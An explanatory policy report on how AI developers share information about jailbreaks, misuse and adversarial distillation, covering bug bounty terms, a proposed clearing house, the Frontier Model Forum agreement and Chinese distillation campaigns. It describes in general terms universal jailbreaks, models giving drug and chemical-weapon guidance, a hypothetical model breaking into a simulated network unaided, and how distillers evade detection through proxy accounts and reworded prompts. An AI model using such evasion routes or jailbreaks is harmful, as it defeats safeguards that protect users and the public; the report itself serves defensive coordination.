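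OpenAI published its half of the exercise on its own website, and Anthropic published the other half on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. However, VentureBeat counted o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with a plainly stated harmful request.

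OpenAI's post included a response to Anthropic's results, so OpenAI had seen them before publishing. It wrote that the findings on misuse broadly matched work it already had under way, and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was significantly better in this area. It credited the improvement partly to its own new training method and did not attribute any change to Anthropic's tests. The clearest benefit it described was exposure to situations it didn't normally test, such as whistleblowing.

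The exercise is good evidence that two competitors can look for flaws in each other's models and publish the results, including unflattering ones, but weaker evidence that they would do so for an urgent flaw. Both had agreed in advance and were examining models already on sale, so neither had to decide whether to raise a flaw with the other unprompted. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot. It thought more standardised testing tools would make repeats easier and saw a particular role for independent testers such as the American and British government institutes.

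### What an outside researcher may tell a second company

People outside the AI developers also find jailbreaks. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, but AI developers were slow to extend them to jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) covered one of the earliest such programs, an invitation-only scheme for repeatable jailbreaks that could produce a variety of harmful outputs. In 2026 the terms for reporting a jailbreak varied by company and subject.

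| Scheme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who can take part | Can the researcher tell another developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Accepted applicants | Unclear; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted participants | Unclear; disclosure requires Anthropic's consent |
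| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None | Anyone | Not applicable |
| Google's AI reward programme | None | Anyone | Not applicable |

OpenAI's biology bounty pays the most. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and ongoing, and doubled the reward. The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's weapons bounty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

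A hypothetical biologist finds a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers from both ChatGPT and Claude. She joins OpenAI's programme, signs the agreement and reports it. If she then tells Anthropic, she may be breaking the agreement, because it covers her findings, including the jailbreak. OpenAI could warn Anthropic itself, but it didn't promise to in its July invitation. She might have avoided the problem by writing to Anthropic before signing anything, but a researcher who doesn't yet know that the jailbreak works on Claude wouldn't think to do that.

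Non-disclosure agreements serve a legitimate purpose by keeping a working jailbreak from criminals until the developer has a defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and object mainly that the required silence has no end date and may also prevent researchers from telling other developers. Their second objection is convincing. Telling a competitor's safety team adds some risk of a leak, but the competitor's users are already exposed to anyone else who finds the jailbreak. It is less clear that researchers should always be able to publish once a developer has a fix, because the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models.

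Elsewhere in its business, Anthropic already allows researchers to share findings with other companies. In its bug bounty for ordinary software flaws, it asks researchers to agree the timing of publication with it, but it also wrote that they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations and that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". In an earlier version of its policy, reproduced by Anthropic (2026), it asked researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately.

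The cyber programme extended this freedom to jailbreaks. Anthropic announced it around 1 July 2026, according to Quartz (2026), as part of its response to the US government's temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5. Participants sign no non-disclosure agreement, can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to any other developer whose models have the flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think political pressure, not a difference in risk, made the cyber terms more open than the weapons terms. The timing fits their explanation, but a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could also do more lasting harm. That would be a reason for stricter secrecy towards the public, though hardly towards another developer with the same flaw.

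Most other schemes leave jailbreaks out. OpenAI (2026) excluded them from its public safety bounty in March 2026 and said it would run occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. The public bounty does accept attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, also exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

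Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. Anthropic's software bounty policy gives an email address for jailbreaks, and since May 2025 the company has accepted reports from people outside its weapons bounty. The complaint is stronger if "safely" means with legal protection and some assurance of a reply. Testing a model for harmful answers can breach its terms of use, and a company that has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme may not extend that programme's legal protection to people who report them.

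### Google's case for a different route

Google had explained why it excluded jailbreaks in October 2025, ten months before Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article. When it launched a reward programme for AI flaws, it asked people to report harmful content through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explained that the buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quoted a statement in which Google said it didn't believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

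Google has a point about the details, since Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms leave them out, but a better form could solve that problem. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they could report a single bad answer but found no way to describe a jailbreaking method. They received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A button may be adequate for reporting a rude or inaccurate reply, but it is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

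The two sides also disagree about how long a fix takes. Google considers the problem long-term, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's many-shot results offer some support to each, since retraining only delayed the jailbreak but screening the requests nearly stopped it in one test. Research by one of the article's authors complicates Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case, because it found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. With that many jailbreaks, a developer can't deal with reports one at a time. Reports would still be useful as examples for training a filter, including a rival's.

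### A clearing house for jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would check who the researcher is, assess how dangerous the jailbreak is against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to respond, and the clearing house would help them share defences, for example by storing examples they could all use to train filters. When the embargo ended, the researcher could publish and would receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearing house would publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

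This would remove the biologist's dilemma, because her agreement would be with the clearing house, not a competitor. It would also take the job of rating jailbreaks away from developers, which have a reason to play them down. Gleave's organisation already has good contacts at several companies, but in its experience they listen, dispute how serious a finding is, and set their own timetable for fixing it.

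The clearing house's store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be extremely attractive to thieves, and if it notified everyone at once, a leak from any recipient would affect all of them. The clearing house would need permission to test each jailbreak on all the companies' models, or it couldn't tell which ones to notify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long the embargo should last, which is the hardest term to set when a flaw may have no complete fix. Developers would also be paying for an organisation that publishes unflattering figures about them. Software companies did come to accept an independent coordinator, CERT/CC, but only after a long struggle with researchers.

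In the meantime, the two authors ask developers to add exceptions to their non-disclosure agreements so that researchers can tell governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to publish their rating criteria, accept reports all year round, regularly use the Frontier Model Forum's channel and say publicly how much they use it. The exceptions seem the easiest of these changes to make, since Anthropic has already given researchers the same freedom in its cyber programme.

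The idea of a coordinator is older than the article. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a paper by 34 authors that called for better protection for researchers and shared infrastructure for reports. Myers, writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the team was also discussing a pilot "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners. The group released its reporting tool, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. It lets anyone fill in a single report about a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and is meant to send that report to every organisation that needs it.

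FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, where, according to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists will review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. The specialists can also issue the standard identification numbers that security staff use to track software flaws, so that two companies can be sure they are discussing the same one. But at launch, FLARE-AI was at the demonstration stage and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A report about five companies' models may therefore reach only some of those companies.

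The Open Secure AI Alliance issued a separate proposal for public comment on 4 August 2026, the day after Barton-Cooper and Gleave published theirs. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) described a confidential channel through which organisations could report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses for the alliance to analyse. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The proposal centres on incidents involving AI agents, so it may not apply to a researcher with an unused jailbreak.

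## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on which findings they may exchange and what a recipient may do with them. They have had a working channel since then, while the clearing house and the alliance's incident channel are still proposals. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement's terms but not the agreement itself.

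### From a mandate to a signature

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to identify good safety practices, support research and help companies, governments and others share information. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 quotes the founding mandate to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for such sharing. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making safety part of that work.

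Frontier Model Forum staff spent about a year working with the members' technical experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to arrange the legal protections. In the meantime, developers warned each other less formally, as Anthropic and Microsoft did in spring 2024 about jailbreaks they had found. On 28 March 2025, twenty months after its launch, the Forum announced that all its members had signed the agreement.

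The Forum did not explain why the drafting took a year, but it has since mentioned two concerns that would have required legal work. The companies wanted to protect their intellectual property, and they had to comply with antitrust law, which limits the agreements competitors can make with each other.

The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the channel, is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member company has one board seat, and four of the six board members held policy or external affairs jobs. The engineers and investigators who deal with jailbreaks and banned accounts work elsewhere in the companies, so the channel is useful only if the information reaches them.

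### What members can share

The Forum has used the same three categories since it announced the agreement. One is vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). Members may share "artifacts" as well as information, so they can presumably send the full text of a jailbreak. Alder's engineers would therefore have had permission to send Birch what it needed, but they would still have had to decide when to send it.

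The threats category covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The Forum mentions potential threat actors, their attack routes and cyber-threat indicators. The Russian-speaking actor who tricked a vendor into handing over several providers' access keys would clearly fall into this category.

Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking offensively, and acting without human direction (autonomy). A developer may discover such a capability in its own tests of a new model, with no attacker involved. If it shares the finding, a competitor whose models are a few months behind would know what to test for.

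The agreement covers only matters unique to frontier AI, so an ordinary security hole in a member's website would not qualify. The announcement described the sharing as narrow and meant for key risks to national security and public safety.

### What a recipient can do with it

Birch's head of security had to promise in writing to use Alder's jailbreak only for testing and repair. Forum members have a standing agreement with a similar limit. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses and wrote that recipients may use shared information only for those purposes.

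| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving systems that detect threats, and building up intelligence such as profiles of threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Changing training to close known safety gaps, for example with artificially generated examples |
| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety and security tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) |
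| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluation possible |
| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Getting better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

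A company that received a jailbreak would probably use it in several ways at once: trying it on its own model, adding it to its regular tests and including it as an example when training a filter.

The list of permitted uses matters mostly because it omits competitive ones. Birch could not quote Alder's jailbreak in a sales pitch to a hospital choosing between the two companies. It also could not use the jailbreak to extract answers from Alder's model and train its own model on them, or use Alder's test results to decide when to launch its next product. The list also omits publication, so a recipient would presumably need the sender's permission to write about what it had received.

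Without such limits, competitors could use a developer's report of a flaw in its own model against it, so developers would probably report very little. The Forum similarly wrote in the May brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The permitted uses address competitive disadvantage but not regulatory penalties, and their effect on legal liability depends on terms that the Forum has not published.

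The limits on using shared information would be hard to enforce. Safe development is a permitted use, so companies can train models on the information. A set of expert hacking questions can teach a model either to refuse them or to answer them better, and only the company's purpose separates the two uses. The same engineers may also work on both safety and products. The Forum has not said whether anyone checks how recipients use the information or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. Members' best protection may be that they would stop sharing information with a company caught doing so.

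### Three borderline cases

Some findings fit a category's wording but have little to do with the agreement's purpose, while others serve the purpose but don't fit the wording. Suppose a tester at Alder finds a prompt that gets its model to tell offensive jokes it would normally refuse. The prompt gets past a safeguard, so it is a vulnerability under the Forum's definition, but offensive jokes don't threaten national security or public safety.

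Alder should try the prompt on other requests. If it also produces malware or instructions for a nerve agent, it is a universal jailbreak and Alder should tell the other developers. If it produces only jokes, sharing it would add to what the Forum's brief calls "low-value noise". This test can miss dangerous prompts, because one that gets only jokes out of Alder's model might get something worse out of Birch's, and Alder's staff have more urgent work than checking for that.

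Sharing is more awkward for Alder if, in testing, one of its unreleased models breaks into a simulated company network without human help. This is plainly a capability of concern, and a warning would prompt Birch to run the same test on its own models. It would also reveal that Alder has a much stronger model close to completion, and perhaps something about how Alder trained it. Under the permitted uses, Birch's managers may not plan around this news, but they would still know it.

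Alder could describe the test and the kind of harm the model could do without giving the exact score, the model's size or the training method. It could also wait until the model is on sale, when competitors can test it for themselves, but the warning would then be much less useful. The Forum's members have discussed a similar problem in biology, and in March 2025 the Forum outlined three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, for the public, for trusted experts only and for the company alone. So the members evidently expect to keep some results to themselves.

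The announcement was also worded more loosely than the category's definition. Its opening sentence mentioned "capability advances", which could include any improvement in a model, but the definition covers only capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under this definition, Alder would have no reason to tell anyone that its new model is much better at accounting.

In the last case, a fraud ring pays for accounts at Alder and Birch and asks the models for love letters to send to lonely pensioners. The ring falls outside the Forum's definition of threats, which concerns attempts to break into models or manipulate them, although investigators would ordinarily call its members threat actors. If the ring had used stolen access keys, the definition would cover it because its access would be unauthorised, though its crimes would still be far from the risks the Forum has in mind.

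Some of the tips between developers described earlier fall outside the agreement for the same reason. The Kenyan political tweets and the dating apps with AI personas do not fit the definition of threats, and neither threatened catastrophe. Companies can still share such cases directly, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan tweets. The Forum may also be more flexible in practice than its definitions suggest, because it briefed members on OpenAI's threat reports, which include scams and propaganda campaigns, before the agreement existed. In its May brief, the Forum wrote that the agreement is for risks that existing channels for more general AI handle badly, and fraud is an old problem with its own channels.

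### How the channel works

The Forum has said it wrote protocols and policies for each category and built a legal and technical system for exchanging information securely and confidentially. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee. The phrase suggests that the agreement is a separate contract from membership, in which case a company could in principle sign it without joining the Forum.

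The public knows little else about how the agreement operates. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links only to the announcement, the February 2026 update and the May 2026 brief. None of them gives the number of items members have exchanged or the time they take to pass on a finding. It is also unclear whether information goes through the Forum's staff or directly from one company to another, and whether a sender can choose which members receive it.

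The Forum has not said whether members have any duty to share. Its announcement refers to "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing", which could mean that companies were free not to sign but have certain obligations once they do, or that they decide each time whether to share. The wording suggests the second meaning, because "voluntary" describes the sharing. If that is right, a member that discovered a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could withhold it from the others without breaking the agreement.

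There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a description of the system could help thieves find where the members store working jailbreaks. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the number of warnings sent in a year or the typical delay. A low number wouldn't necessarily be embarrassing either, because Meserole told the subcommittee that channels like this should prioritize useful signals over volume.

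### What members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information under the agreement, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols".

A repository in this sense is presumably a collection of jailbreaks that engineers can run in bulk. A recipient could try all of them on its own model overnight and use the ones that work as examples for its filters. This is useful even if most of the jailbreaks are old, because attackers often recombine known techniques. The Forum has not said whether members also use the channel for urgent warnings about newly found jailbreaks.

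The Forum's statement covers all three categories, but none of its examples is a threat actor or a dangerous capability. That may only reflect the writer's choice of examples. Members may also have found flaws easiest to share, since a jailbreak reveals less about a company's users than an account record does, and less about its plans than a test result does.

By May 2026 the Forum was making the stronger claim that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", and it called the results of the first year "promising". It didn't describe any of the improvements, and outsiders can't check the claim.

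The most distinctive product of the first year is joint material on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both ask a model how to find unprotected computers on a network. The Forum used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practices for answering such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing models' answers.

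Besides passing on warnings, the companies are working out together where a model should stop helping. They have good reason to, because if one company's model refuses a question and another's answers it, a determined user can simply switch, as the covert platform for life scientists did. Shared practice would make switching less useful. It would also mean that competitors were coordinating on what their products refuse to do, and if they set the limits too strictly, legitimate researchers would have no alternative.

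In February the Frontier Model Forum said it hoped to share more about this material later in the year. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review everything the Forum publishes on AI and cyber threats beforehand. As of 10 September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no titles mentioning dual-use prompts. The nearest match was a July brief on testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks, which may or may not have come out of the agreement.

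### Whether anyone else has joined

The Forum described the exchange among its members as a first step. In February it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. In June, Meserole named the same six members and said all were party to the agreement, but he mentioned no outside signatory.

There is no public sign that anyone has joined since. The most recent membership news on the September list of publications was Amazon and Meta joining in 2024. In November the Forum released a system for rating cyber jailbreaks. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included supportive statements from executives at every member except Meta, but none from a new participant. A pilot with an outside company could be running privately, but after nine months the Forum had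 not announced one.

The obvious candidate is SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, which has accepted other voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of its models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. It later joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Neither arrangement was designed for sharing jailbreaks with competitors.

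SpaceXAI might have difficulty joining the Forum. According to the annual report, a member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented track record on safety, and a clear intention to contribute. SpaceXAI meets the first condition. Its safety record is more doubtful, since Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he reported a chemical weapons jailbreak. A safety requirement makes sense for a body that writes best practice, but requiring it for receiving warnings would exclude the companies that need them most. A separate agreement that non-members can sign would avoid this problem.

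The government does not appear to take part either, although the founders' mandate explicitly mentioned governments. In May the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI, and advised policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of building new ones. An agency may therefore learn of a dangerous capability from one company while the other five do not, or the reverse.

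Government agencies could contribute intelligence on hacking groups that no AI company can collect. But companies might be more guarded if officials took part. Meserole asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had voluntarily given an agency. He also said that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how fast AI's hacking abilities were improving, which is a good argument for giving at least some agencies access to the capabilities category.

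Three of the members want to create a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. None of these tasks duplicates the agreement, but if the body collected incident reports from the three developers, it would quickly learn things that the other three members would want to know.

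### How narrow the agreement should be

The agreement is narrow in both subject and membership, and the arguments for each are different. The Forum's case for a narrow subject is strong. If members could send each other anything related to safety, the few people at each company who can fix a biological weapons jailbreak would have to look for it among reports of rude answers and fake reviews. Specialists are also more likely to keep taking part if most of what they receive concerns their own work. The drawback is that there is no equivalent standing channel for fraud and propaganda, which make up much of the misuse that developers report publicly.

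A small membership limits leaks and helps build trust. Six companies that have worked together since 2024 can probably be franker with each other than twenty could. The Forum also argues that its members are the organisations at the frontier and those most directly engaged in building the defences. This fits most of the leading American developers, but it doesn't explain SpaceXAI's absence.

FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak, each for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up. FAR.AI concluded that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. On that view, excluding SpaceXAI from the channel leaves a large gap. But Google was a founding member of the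 Forum and had been party to the agreement for more than a year, so access to the channel evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Admitting SpaceXAI would give it the chance to improve Grok, though the company would decide whether to do so.

Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere might benefit more from finished tools, like filters and test sets, than from a large collection of jailbreaks. Some may not have the staff to work through the collection, and a leak from a poorly protected company would hurt everyone. The Forum plans to develop finished tools and distribute them beyond its membership. This would share defences without disclosing the attacks, but small companies would still have to wait for the Forum to decide what to release.

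Chinese developers are the hardest to include. In his testimony, Meserole treated foreign rivals' copying of American models as a security threat in itself, and he noted that American companies need guidance on what export control law lets them share. A company that sent a Chinese competitor a jailbreak that works on American models would take a serious risk. Yet attackers can use Chinese models too, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI described involved several of them. Limited cooperation might follow the example of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, whose organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models. A Forum member could likewise tell a Chinese developer about a jailbreak that works on that developer's model, after checking that it fails on everyone else's.

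Some of those developers, and some Western ones, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested a range of models with 1,849 hacking-related misuse prompts for *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, published by the AI testing and data company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model tested did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

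A warning about a new jailbreak would do little to protect a model that attackers can download, because they often don't need a jailbreak and a fix wouldn't reach the copies they already have. The developer could make better use of the Forum's datasets of dual-use prompts when training its next model. These datasets could be the easiest part of the agreement to extend to outsiders, because a company that receives them learns which requests other developers consider unacceptable without necessarily learning how to get past anyone's safeguards. But an attacker could use the most dangerous questions in them as a list of things to ask.

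## Sharing signs that a competitor is copying a model

In adversarial distillation, a rival company uses a developer's model to build its own. This harms the developer itself, at least at first, whereas hackers and fraudsters use the model to harm other people. Several developers have begun to share information about distillation with each other.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Engineers put a large set of questions to the teacher, collect its answers, and train the student to predict each next word in them. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave it, so the penalty is 2.3 for a word given a 10% probability and 0.1 for one given 90%. Lowering the average penalty over millions of answers makes the student write more like the teacher.

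The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and engineers can use the grades in further training.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells cloud tools for doing so. Distillation becomes adversarial when a company does it to a competitor's model, at scale and against the competitor's terms of service. The technique is the same in both cases, so a developer usually can't tell from a single request what the user will do with the answer.

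### The disclosures of February 2026

Google and OpenAI raised the problem of model copying on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that private companies and researchers around the world frequently tried to extract Gemini's abilities, but did not name them. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Judging by the questions, the sender seemed to be trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google wrote that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

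In a memo to the US House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

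The fullest account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
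| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, although OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have been getting most of its material elsewhere, or Anthropic may have detected only a small part of DeepSeek's campaign. Anthropic couldn't tell which from its own records alone.

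Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The numbers had grown considerably by September, when Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. DeepSeek's came to 12.1 million in 14 days, or about 860,000 a day. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because Anthropic measured them over different periods, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out.

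Not every exchange is a training example. Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of them for training.

The accused companies have said little in public, and none of the three had responded to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed covered them. Chinese officials have said more. The embassy in Washington called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and EconoTimes quoted the commerce ministry calling the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Both denials were general and didn't explain the traffic. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had also threatened countermeasures if the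 United States tried to constrain its AI models.

On 8 September, three American security agencies supported the developers' accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu. Five of the six are also among the seven companies Anthropic named. This agreement is only modest extra evidence, because the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data.

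The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The mistake doesn't undermine the general finding, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

A company that wants millions of answers can collect them from several developers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wrote a set of hacking puzzles and used another American developer's best model to solve them. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. The other developer could see the puzzles and its own model's answers but not the grading, while Anthropic saw the grading but not the accounts that had collected the answers.

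Resellers make it harder to tell who is copying a model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies often use proxy services, known as transfer stations, which open accounts under false identities and sell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Some traffic also arrives through cloud companies that resell the models and keep their own records of who is paying. According to the three agencies, other intermediaries automatically remove user details, and the distillers' software switches routes when a developer blocks one.

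In a hypothetical campaign, a company wants three million answers a month and divides the work equally among Alder, Birch and a cloud service, with 1,000 accounts at each. Each account sends about 33 requests a day, which is normal for a programmer. Alder can find the campaign only by noticing that a thousand apparently unrelated customers want the same kind of help, and even then it sees only a third of the requests.

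Tracing an account to a reseller may not reveal which company is using it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some distillers never query the developer's model themselves. Proxy services often save their customers' conversations without permission, and AI companies can buy them. Because the prompts come from people with real questions, the developer's records may show no sign of distillation. Martindale considered this much harder to stop than direct extraction. The best evidence of a sale would be in the proxy service's records, which developers can't get by sharing information with each other.

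### The signals that companies could compare

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified four kinds of information that developers could usefully pool, according to Just Security's August 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

| Signal | Example from a known campaign or official advice | How a distiller can avoid a match |
|---|---|---|
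| Account indicators | Payment methods that several DeepSeek accounts shared | Stolen cards and disposable email addresses |
| Network origins | Moonshot's proxy network of 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan | Connections that appear to come from ordinary homes |
| Behaviour patterns | New accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows | Mixing in ordinary customers' requests |
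| Hashed prompts | The fixed instruction that Alibaba added to every request | Rewording the prompt |

Fraud investigations commonly use account details, addresses and patterns of activity, but hashed prompts are less familiar. Alder may not want to send Birch its customers' prompts, especially as some of those customers will turn out to be innocent, so it can send hashes instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always produces the same string, and there is no practical way to reverse the calculation.

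Alder hashes the prompts it suspects and sends Birch the hashes. Birch hashes the prompts in its own records and looks for matches. A match means both companies received exactly the same text, and Birch can then investigate the account that sent it. In principle, Birch learns nothing about prompts it hasn't received itself.

Exact comparison is weak because changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and this method would miss most of them.

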